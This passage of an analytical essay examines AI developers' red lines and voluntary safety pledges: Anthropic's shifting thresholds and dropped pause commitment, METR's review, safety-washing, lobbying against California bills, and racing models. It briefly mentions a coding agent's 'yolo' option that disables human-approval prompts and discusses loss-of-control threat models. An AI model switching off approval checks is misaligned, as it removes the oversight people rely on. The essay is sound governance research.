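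Sometimes testing narrows while the threshold's definition stays broad. Anthropic sorts its models into AI Safety Levels, each with stricter safeguards than the last. A model meets one threshold for the third level if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released that February, reports that the company runs no chemical evaluations of its own because it prioritizes biological risks. It relies on partners for the rest and monitors for chemical misuse. That priority is defensible, since a pandemic could kill far more people than a chemical attack, and the model received third-level safeguards anyway. Still, readers of the results learn much more about biological risks than about the other dangers the threshold covers.

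**Moving a threshold.** Anthropic also asked experts with doctorates to use the model to help write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted up to 18 critical failures in each protocol. Fewer failures mean more dangerous help. In earlier rounds, Anthropic treated an average below 4.5 failures as an important warning sign. For Opus 4.6 it lowered the figure to 1.8, so a model must now be considerably more useful to set off the warning. Anthropic says the new figure better represents the obstacles people would meet when carrying out such a protocol in a laboratory. The change made no difference this time, because the group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, above both thresholds. Reaching either threshold would not have automatically triggered stricter safeguards, since Anthropic uses such figures only to inform its decision.

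**Changing the test.** Anthropic's line on automated AI research shows that a developer can keep a threshold but change how it judges whether a model has reached it. Anthropic had planned to rule out the fourth safety level for models that scored below set levels on its benchmarks, and Opus 4.6 roughly reached those levels. The company then based its decision mainly on staff impressions of the model and a survey of 16 employees. The employees were asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Eleven thought this unlikely. Anthropic contacted the other five and concluded that they had misjudged the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

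METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined this survey at Anthropic's invitation. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. All 16 employees could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40 per cent, which would offer little reassurance. The survey's introduction described it as one of the main inputs to the decision, and it asked about abilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic also questioned only the five employees whose answers implied more risk, and one of them never directly said that the model fell short. METR had no reason to think the company had pressed them hard.

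METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likewise thought that Anthropic had chosen the right safety level but that the system for choosing it "has broken down". Anthropic had foreseen the difficulty. When it released the previous model, it promised to write, for each later and more capable frontier model, a sabotage risk report that met the stricter level's standard, so that compliance wouldn't depend on such subjective judgements. It published one for Opus 4.6.

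**Adding an exception.** The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling, but the whaling convention let governments issue permits for scientific research. Búzás recounts that Japan began a large research programme in 1987, just after the ban took effect, and kept hunting. In AI the usual exception is a safeguard that supposedly makes the forbidden thing safe. *Smokey, This is not 'Nam* describes how "no agentic access", meaning no AI that acts online by itself, became "agentic access, with mitigations". One mitigation is to make the system ask a person before it acts. The post quotes a coding agent's instructions for using an option nicknamed "yolo" to switch these requests off.

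Since April 2025 OpenAI has reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". These conditions make the clause better than a silent retreat, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them. If every developer adopted the same clause, the least careful company could free all the others from their requirements. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause, in response to competition, according to a CNN report quoted by Currier (2026).

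None of these changes proves bad faith, and without bad faith they aren't evasion in Búzás's sense. He looks for conduct that makes little sense except as a way around a rule. When banking rules imposed costs on credit guarantees longer than a year, banks issued 364-day guarantees and kept renewing them. An AI developer would be acting similarly if it raised a threshold shortly before releasing a model that had crossed the old one. Anthropic's virology threshold doesn't fit this pattern. The research survey comes closer, since the company turned to it once the model had reached the benchmark scores, but benchmarks that every new model passes do need replacing.

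### What would show that crossed lines weaken later ones

A rise in breaches after the first wouldn't prove Manheim's point, because competition could push a company over one line and then the next whether or not anyone objected to the first breach. Researchers would need to compare what happens to similar lines after others condemn a breach and after they let one pass. They could also run an experiment in which some officials read about earlier unpunished breaches before deciding how to respond to a new one. If Manheim is right, those officials should be more willing than the rest to let it go.

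Some evidence from international law supports his view. *When intelligence accountability backfires* (Duroy, 2026) traces how states loosen legal limits on their intelligence services without changing any text. In 2022 an American strike killed the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri on a balcony in Kabul. President Biden did not claim that the killing was lawful, and governments other than the Taliban praised it or kept quiet. Duroy argues that this kind of silence makes a norm look optional and shows other states that breaking it has few consequences.

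Legal excuses can also do damage. An excuse makes the rule vaguer if other states dispute it, and clearer but more permissive if they accept it. Courts that endorse such excuses may turn a limit on conduct into a set of procedures to follow. Duroy confines these conclusions to intelligence, where states are unusually secretive and rarely hold one another to account. Her legal analysis shows how a norm can loosen, but it can't show how many later killings would have happened anyway.

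Her cases also concern repeated breaches of the same norms, while Manheim fears that crossing one line weakens different ones. The evidence for that kind of spillover in AI is closer to anecdote. *AI 154 Claw Your Way to the Top* (2026) quotes the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who wrote that the track record of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave nobody grounds to believe in his red lines on advertising or anything else. Hammond was extending his distrust over advertising to every other promise, much as Manheim would predict, but he is only one critic.

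Breaches can also strengthen a norm. Lesch (2023), in *From Norm Violations to Norm Development*, studied the prohibition of torture and found that violations help to develop norms when courts, commissions of inquiry or expert committees rule on them, because each ruling settles what the norm forbids. Expert committees often can't punish anyone, so a body that could only rule that a developer or government had crossed an AI red line might still prevent some of the harm Manheim describes. None of the declarations made by November 2026 created such a body.

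## The charge that signing serves to avoid regulation

A declaration that restrains none of its signatories can still influence legislators, who have less reason to pass a law against a danger if they believe companies are already dealing with it. Some critics think this is why companies sign. Critics often call the practice safety-washing, which means using safety pledges to gain a reputation for care that a company's conduct does not support. But a company could keep every promise it made and still cite those promises to argue that a law is unnecessary, or break them with no law in prospect.

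### From greenwashing to safety-washing

By 2018 critics of technology companies were complaining of "ethics washing". The term comes from "greenwashing", which the environmentalist Jay Westerveld is usually credited with coining in 1986, after hotels asked guests to save the planet by reusing their towels. In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, Wagner (2018) argued that policymakers who agreed that something must be done about technology, but not on what, were turning to ethics as an easy alternative to regulation. He described a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team kept stressing how ethically the company behaved. She blamed the British government for a scandal involving DeepMind, in which 1.6 million people's health data was shared without a legal basis.

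The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made this charge about red lines in particular, after serving on the expert group that wrote the European Commission's 2019 AI ethics guidelines. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that the group first asked Metzinger and a colleague to define what nobody in Europe should do with AI. Their list included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring and automatic facial recognition. Industry representatives, including lobbyists, made up half of the 52 members. They pressed the group to delete the term "red lines", and neither it nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final text. Metzinger accused companies of cultivating ethical debates to postpone or prevent laws, and said that politicians sometimes did the same. The group had in fact suspended its discussion of legislation the previous November because it feared the guidelines would be late.

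This episode doesn't fit well with the view that unenforced red lines are cheap talk. The guidelines bound nobody, yet industry representatives still thought the words worth removing. They may have feared that a list of prohibitions would become the basis for a law. The EU's AI Act later included bans close to two of the items on Metzinger's list. Metzinger also praised the guidelines, calling them the best in the world on the subject in an article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*.

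AI researchers also use "safetywashing" for a narrower problem with tests. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely dozens of models' results on safety benchmarks correlated with a general capability score. For MT-Bench, which rates how well chatbots satisfy human preferences, the correlation was 79 per cent. A developer could therefore train a bigger model, see its "alignment" score rise and advertise this as progress on safety. This can be an honest mistake, and it can happen when there is no pledge to sign or regulation to avoid.

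### Doing just enough

In 2000 the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett worked out when companies would profit from using voluntary restraint to avoid regulation. In their model of pollution, companies first decide how much to clean up. Citizens then decide whether to spend time and money campaigning for a law. If they do, both sides lobby over how strict it should be. Companies can prevent the campaign by cleaning up just enough that citizens would gain too little from a law to justify campaigning for it.

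Suppose an AI safety law would be worth 10 to the public and a campaign for it would cost 4. If developers voluntarily take precautions worth 5, a law would add 5, so the campaign goes ahead. If they take precautions worth slightly more than 6, a law would add less than 4 and nobody campaigns. Developers have no reason to do more than that. If the campaign cost 9, they could stop at slightly more than 1, so the precautions they take depend on how easily their critics can organise. Maxwell and his colleagues found some evidence for this in American data on toxic chemicals, where companies cut their releases more when conservation groups had more members.

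The public isn't necessarily worse off when companies pre-empt a law. In the example, the public gets 6 (10 minus 4) from a successful campaign and slightly more if companies pre-empt it. But this assumes that people can see what the companies are doing. If developers take precautions worth 1 and a well-worded pledge makes them look worth 7, the campaign still stops, and the public ends up 5 worse off than if it had campaigned successfully. A pledge without verification makes it easier for developers to exaggerate their precautions in this way, or to take real precautions and relax them once their critics lose interest.

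### What happened in the chemical industry

The best-known test of self-regulation without sanctions concerns American chemical companies. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and over the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. In 1989 the industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but members graded their own progress and set their own pollution targets, much as the companies that signed the Seoul commitments set their own risk thresholds. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

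King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with the rest of the industry from 1987 to 1996. They could do this because American law requires factories above a certain size to report their toxic emissions, whether or not they have signed anything. Their data covered 3,606 sites belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. For each year, they estimated what a site of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored every site by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

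Firms that polluted more than their size and line of business predicted were more likely to be members of the programme. This fits the suspicion that firms joined to protect themselves, although large firms and well-known brands were also more likely to join. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. But this gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms. That method could estimate the programme's effect only from the few firms that joined or left after 1990, so the evidence was limited. King and Lenox were fairly confident that the programme hadn't made its members improve faster than other firms, but cautious about saying that it had slowed them down.

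Over the same years, the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may even have helped by directing attention to firms outside it. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that Lenox credited the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency. In the same article, a defender of the programme replied that the industry had since modernised its codes and added a security programme with third-party verification.

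King and Lenox's study supports only part of the charge. It shows that firms could enjoy the reputation of membership in Responsible Care without improving faster than other firms, but it didn't test whether the programme kept Congress from passing laws. Together with the evidence of Maxwell and his colleagues, the study suggests that chemical companies responded more to the threat of regulation than to their own pledge. King and Lenox contrast the programme with self-regulation in American nuclear power, which a previous study had judged highly successful. There the industry's own inspectors could report a plant to the federal regulator, which once ordered a shutdown. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, and often on third parties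 to check compliance.

### AI companies and binding rules

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Congress for an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems. A month later Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, published documents showing that in September 2022 OpenAI had urged European officials not to class general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as "high risk". That label carries legal duties on transparency and human oversight. OpenAI described its own safeguards at length and called its approach to reducing risk "industry-leading". The European Parliament's draft of June 2023 left out the wording OpenAI disliked and gave such systems a shorter list of duties. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now complained that companies boast about their safety measures but refuse proposals to make them the legal minimum.

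OpenAI replied that officials had asked for its views and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. Its main argument, which Google and Microsoft also made, was that the strictest duties should fall on whoever uses a model for a risky purpose. That position is reasonable whatever the motive. The case also predates the voluntary safety commitments that OpenAI and other leading developers made to the White House in July 2023, so OpenAI was citing its own practices, rather than a signed pledge, as a reason for lighter rules.

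In 2024, opponents of California's SB 1047 cited the White House commitments in arguing against the bill. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety protocols and undergo audits, and it would have let the state's attorney general go to court before any harm occurred. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), from a coalition of trade groups, urged legislators to vote no. The coalition said that it wanted a national approach and that many of its members had signed the commitments for that reason.

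OpenAI (2024) also mentioned those commitments in its letter against the bill, along with the declarations governments had signed at Bletchley and Seoul. It argued mainly that dangers such as biological weapons were a matter of national security, which federal agencies understood better than state ones, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies and drive away engineers. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, answered that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since OpenAI's objection to the enforcement provisions was that state agencies would do the enforcing. OpenAI said it supported three federal bills instead. By OpenAI's description, these would have backed the government's AI Safety Institute, widened access to research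 computing and paid for education, so they would have required little of developers.

Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) reports that Meta wrote that the bill would "deter AI innovation" and that Google raised concerns too. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the House of Representatives, also opposed the bill in a letter published by the House Science Committee (2024). OpenAI quoted her warning that developers might leave the state or withhold their models from it.

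Anthropic had made the same White House commitments but reached a different view of the bill. It first asked for changes, and legislators adopted many of them, including dropping a proposed regulator for frontier models. Anthropic (2024) then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain. Its reasons amount to a criticism of voluntary pledges like those it had made. It said that some developers still had no safety policy, that nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its own, and that outsiders couldn't verify whether companies followed theirs. Anthropic also doubted that Congress would act in time. Newsom vetoed the bill.

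**Federal pre-emption.** After the veto, companies and investors put more effort into stopping states from regulating AI at all. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed to the Trump administration that developers who voluntarily worked with the federal government should be exempt from state rules on frontier models. That August it suggested to Newsom that California treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI said it wanted to spare companies duplicate rules. The EU code is a weak example of washing because it is backed by a binding law. A federal agreement need not be, so a company could have met a legal duty by signing a voluntary document.

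The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws in May 2025, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July. Supporters argued that conflicting state laws would hold American companies back in competition with China. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the ban and asked for a federal transparency standard. In December, President Donald Trump directed the Justice Department by executive order to challenge state AI laws in court.

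People on both sides also spent heavily on elections. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million. It soon singled out Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. Brockman gave his own money, so his donation doesn't prove what OpenAI wanted, but legislators in other states almost certainly saw that sponsoring such a bill could draw well-funded opposition. Meta set up its own political groups. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour regulation.

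### Governments that sign declarations and oppose treaties

Governments can use soft law in a similar way. At UN talks on autonomous weapons in December 2021, many states wanted a treaty, but the United States proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead. It argued that a code would help states behave responsibly and apply the existing laws of war. The talks work by consensus, so the United States could have blocked a treaty without offering anything in its place. Unlike a company, which has to persuade legislators that a law is unnecessary, a state with a veto needs a declaration only to make its refusal look better.

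The Trump administration has been more open about its opposition. According to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*, its AI Action Plan complained that too many international efforts promoted burdensome regulations or vague "codes of conduct". In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected global governance of AI by international bodies. Signing the undemanding Delhi statement five months later did not contradict that position, but the list of signatories alone would have misled a reader about what the American government would accept.

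According to Transformer, senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which demands enforcement, when it came out, but their chief executives did not. If companies signed safety statements only to look responsible, one might expect their leaders to have signed the *Global Call* too. They may have held back because it asks for binding rules, as critics would predict, or because they disliked its vagueness, as some supporters of regulation did.

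### Whether hypocrisy can trap the hypocrite

Some defenders of declarations accept that many signatories are insincere but think signing may bind them anyway. The philosopher Jon Elster wrote of the "civilizing force of hypocrisy". People who argue in public have to present their interests as principles, and they sometimes follow a principle even when it becomes inconvenient because dropping it would embarrass them.

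Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink described a similar process for human rights in 1999, which they called the spiral model. At first, a government that represses its critics denies that foreigners have any right to judge it. As pressure grows, it makes concessions it considers minor, such as freeing a few prisoners or signing a treaty. Campaigners then quote its own words against it, and it begins to argue about whether it has complied instead of whether the rule applies. In the last two phases, it accepts the rule in law and comes to follow it routinely. The process can stall at any point, especially if the government has little need for foreign approval or campaigners at home are too weak to keep up the pressure.

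Wiener tried something like this with his next bill, SB 53. In a press release, the California State Senate notes that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntary commitments to test their models and adopt safety protocols, and it presents the bill as a way to codify them. This made it hard for the companies to argue that compliance was impossible, since they said they were already doing what the bill required. Trade groups had also made it harder for themselves to object. In a letter asking Newsom to veto SB 1047, published by the technology trade association CCIA (2024), they had said they would support "doing something similar" by executive order or in a bill the following year.

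The companies' earlier promises probably made California's SB 53 easier to pass, but they also limited it, since a law that codifies existing promises requires little that is new. Anthropic supported the bill, while CCIA and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless it was amended, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Before the bill became law, amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and dropped the requirement that developers publish risk assessments of models used only inside the company.

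Critics also can't easily exploit hypocrisy that stays hidden. Altman called for regulation in public while his company sought lighter duties in Brussels, and few people noticed until Perrigo obtained the documents through freedom-of-information requests. A company that is caught can withdraw the promise instead of keeping it, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause.

### Telling washing from honest disagreement

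Opposing a bill doesn't prove that a company's pledges were insincere. People who worried about AI risks could reasonably dislike some provisions of SB 1047, and Anthropic feared that clumsy rules would discredit the idea of regulating such risks. Critics who dismiss every pledge as a cover for bad behaviour have no way to recognise a sincere one. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, warns against treating all talk of ethics this way.

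A better test is how a company responds when its objection is met. Anthropic listed the changes it wanted, got many of them and then said the bill was probably worth having. OpenAI said in 2024 that it opposed state regulation because federal regulation would be better. In March 2025 it proposed removing the state rules and relying on voluntary cooperation with the federal government, which makes its earlier reason less convincing. The trade groups are harder to judge because they opposed SB 53 only as it stood, and a group that asks for amendments may want a better law or a weaker one.

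Wagner proposed minimum standards for ethical commitments that would remove some of this guesswork. They include independent outside oversight and a clear statement of how a commitment relates to existing law, especially where the two conflict. Developers could go further and state, when they sign a declaration, which promises they would accept as legal duties. A company that then lobbied against a bill containing only those promises could not easily claim that its objection was about details.

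## The case that developers' own interests do the work

A company that lost control of a powerful system, or whose product helped someone start a pandemic, would suffer along with everyone else. For some red lines, then, it seems wrong to assume, as critics of declarations mostly do, that a company gains by crossing them and so can be stopped only by outside pressure. Some people conclude that red lines against catastrophe are redundant, because developers would respect them even if nobody had drawn them. Others conclude that these lines are self-enforcing, because each developer would respect them as long as its rivals did.

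If developers would avoid the prohibited conduct whatever their rivals did, red lines are redundant and diplomats are wasting their time negotiating them. If the lines are instead self-enforcing, a declaration is worth having even without penalties, because each company needs to know where the line is and whether its rivals accept it. The companies are then in a stag hunt, where each would rather stop than risk a disaster but sees no point in stopping if another will carry on.

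### An illustration in dollars

The following figures are invented. Suppose a firm gains $10 billion by proceeding with a new system, which adds a 0.5 per cent chance of a disaster that would cost the firm $1 trillion. The firm calculates correctly but counts only its own losses, so it expects to lose $5 billion and proceeds. If the disaster would also cost everyone else $100 trillion, the expected harm to them is $500 billion, or 50 times what the firm gains.

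This firm would stop by itself only if the added chance of disaster exceeded 1 per cent, whereas someone who counted everyone's losses would stop it at about 0.01 per cent. When the risk is between those two figures, the firm profits from crossing a line that everyone else has good reason to want. Estimates of AI risk are so uncertain that a firm could honestly believe its own risk was anywhere in that range.

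Now suppose the added chance is 2 per cent. The firm's expected loss is $20 billion, so it would stop if it were alone. If it believes a rival will proceed anyway, its choice depends on whether the two systems pose separate dangers. If each could cause its own disaster, the firm still adds almost 2 percentage points to the risk by proceeding, so it still stops. But if the chance of disaster is 2 per cent whether one firm proceeds or both do, stopping protects nobody and costs the firm $10 billion.

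| Added chance of disaster | Rival stops | Rival proceeds, separate danger | Rival proceeds, same danger either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per cent | Firm proceeds, $5 billion better off | Proceeds, $5 billion better off | Proceeds, $10 billion better off |
| 2 per cent | Firm stops, avoiding a $10 billion net loss | Stops, avoiding almost as much | Proceeds, $10 billion better off |

A red line is therefore redundant when the risk is high and each firm's system is a separate danger. It can be self-enforcing when the risk is high and the danger is common to both, since each firm then does what it expects the other to do. With these numbers, a firm stops if it thinks the chance of its rival stopping is above 1/2, which is a much easier condition to meet than the 7/8 in Aumann's game. A promise to stop would also be more believable, because a firm that secretly meant to proceed would gain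 nothing from its rival's restraint. But if the two firms compete for the same customers, such a firm would gain, and Aumann's objection would apply again.

At 0.5 per cent, both firms want to proceed, so red lines are neither redundant nor self-enforcing. An agreement between the firms wouldn't help, because the people who bear most of the risk aren't party to it.

A firm may also think it is safer than its rival. If the rival's system would carry a 3 per cent risk and its own only 2 per cent, and building first would keep the rival from building at all, then going ahead lowers the expected harm to everyone else by $1 trillion, so even a firm that cared only about other people would do it. But several firms can believe this about themselves at once, and they can't all be right.

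### Harm a company could never pay for

Making the firm pay for the harm it does to others is only a partial remedy, as *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows. Someone with $30,000 in assets treats a possible liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because a court can take only $30,000. Similarly, an electricity company worth $100 million may spend too little on the safety of a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. Insurance doesn't fully solve the problem. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover for $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims, so many people in that position would sensibly buy less cover or none.

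Shavell also found that the legal rule matters. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less than the required care. Suppose the firm in the illustration could spend $4.5 billion on precautions that cut the chance of disaster from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent, and that its $1 trillion loss would consist entirely of court-ordered damages. Under strict liability, the precautions save it 0.4 per cent of $1 trillion, or $4 billion, so it doesn't buy them. Under negligence, a firm that takes the required precautions owes nothing after a disaster, so they save it the full 0.5 per cent, or $5 billion, and it buys them.

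A red line could serve as the standard of care only if a court applied it, and an unenforced declaration has no court to apply it. The negligence rule also would not help if the disaster itself destroyed the company, because the company would lose everything no matter how careful it had been.

### Racing to be first

Competition can lead developers to act against their own interests, even when they would lose everything in a disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and some maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

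A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all *n* teams have chosen the same safety level, *s*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to the team, so the higher chance of winning raises its expected payoff by ε*se*/μ. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and the cut makes that win less safe, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal at *s* = μ/(*en*). If that figure is 1 or more, the teams choose full safety.

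The table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues for teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2. At these values, differences in skill matter more than differences in caution.

| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0 | 33 per cent | 42 per cent |
| Five teams | 60 per cent | 67 per cent | 67 per cent |

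With two ignorant teams, a red line requiring full safety is redundant. With five, every team would do better if all were fully safe, since each would then have a 20 per cent chance of success instead of 8 per cent. But a team that expected the rest to be fully safe would still gain by being less safe, so the agreement wouldn't be self-enforcing.

More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. At an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent. Only weak teams take risks in that version, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

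The model's result on information weakens the case for making developers more open. A leading team that knows a rival is close behind has reason to cut safety, which it might not have if it knew nothing about its rivals' progress. But the teams in the model learn about capabilities, while an inspector checking a red line would mainly want to know about safety. In AI the two are hard to separate, because many proposed lines are capability thresholds, and testing for them reveals to rivals how advanced a system is. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can also hinder the trust an agreement needs. Their model is deliberately simple, with one race and one winner, but real companies release a series of systems and may learn from accidents with earlier ones.

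### Loss of control as a shared danger

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that governments tempted to race have misread their own interests. They start from the assumptions behind the case for racing: that the first state to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at almost every mental task, would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are well-informed and care above all about survival. They then examine what else these assumptions imply.

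Katzke and Futerman argue that a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. The system would give a decisive advantage only if it improved extremely fast, because otherwise other states could catch up, and control should be hardest when improvement is that fast. A race would also leave less time to work on control. They don't estimate how likely loss of control is. They add that rivals might attack the project before it was finished, and that whoever controlled a successful project would have enough power to end liberal democracy at home.

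They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

The conclusion depends on what leaders believe. A government confident that it can control its system, and finish building it before anyone attacks, would rather win the race than join in mutual restraint, which puts it back in a prisoner's dilemma. The danger to democracy may not deter it either, because a ruler who wants more power would see weaker democracy as a benefit.

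Katzke and Futerman also do not think a declaration would be enough. They want states to verify one another's restraint, and they are optimistic about verification because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and to stand apart from the rest of the economy. That may be true of a secret government programme, but it is less true of private developers, who sell the models they are trying to improve.

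### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

The best-documented test of a developer's self-interest is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. The first version, from September 2023, matched levels of capability with required safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. Under a later version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. It would then admit how dangerous AI had become and press the US government to regulate.

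On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do. The measures for the whole industry are more demanding, and Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company also promised a public roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

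Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argued that if one developer paused while the rest carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

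Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the thresholds proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't show that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial hadn't shown that the risk was high either. American politics had turned against regulation. Some of the later safeguards, such as protecting a model against theft by the most capable states, might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic said it could have defined these safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

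Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He described an "enormous amount of pressure" inside Anthropic to find that its models lacked dangerous capabilities, because the opposite finding would have required a pause. He didn't think the company had made unreasonable calls, but he wished the pressure weren't there. His account suggests that when crossing a red line has severe consequences, a company has a strong motive not to notice that it has crossed it, so someone else needs to judge.

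Karnofsky also denied that developers were in a prisoner's dilemma. He wrote that some companies not far behind the leaders would see another company's pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning". He seems to mean that they wouldn't choose mutual restraint even if they could have it. If he is right, a red line among developers can't be self-enforcing until those companies change their minds or fall out of the race.

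In the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's essay, Oliver Habryka objected that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company so that it couldn't back out later. In his view, a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Other commenters said that people had chosen careers based on the promise. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom, and that he had always expected the policy to change fundamentally.

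Some of the critics nevertheless thought Anthropic was right to drop the commitment. Habryka called the old policy unworkable, but said the company should still answer for breaking its word. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credited the company for admitting the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking the promise. He also noticed that the new policy is looser than the old escape clause, because Anthropic no longer has to wait for a reckless rival to cross a threshold first.

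Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, thought poorly of the update at first but came to view it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and preferred honesty about that to a promise it wouldn't keep. But they thought a pause would have been a credible sign that the company considered the danger serious, and might have prompted others to act. They worried that other developers would copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. They also pointed out that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

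Karnofsky conceded that regulators might now dismiss the industry-wide recommendations as "just cheap talk" or conclude that they couldn't leave safety to the companies. He thought both readings were mostly true.

The old policy wasn't redundant while it lasted. Karnofsky credits it with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons than they would otherwise have been, because the public goal got many busy departments to cooperate. He is an insider defending his own project, but he also says which parts went badly. By his account, a voluntary line changed the company's conduct when compliance was difficult but manageable. Anthropic removed the line once complying might have meant stopping for years.

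Version 3.0 still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving models that could double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match their level of safety before continuing. The second commitment resembles a self-enforcing agreement because Anthropic will hold back if everyone else does. But the commitment requires strong evidence about every competitor with such a model, so one secretive competitor is enough to release Anthropic from it.

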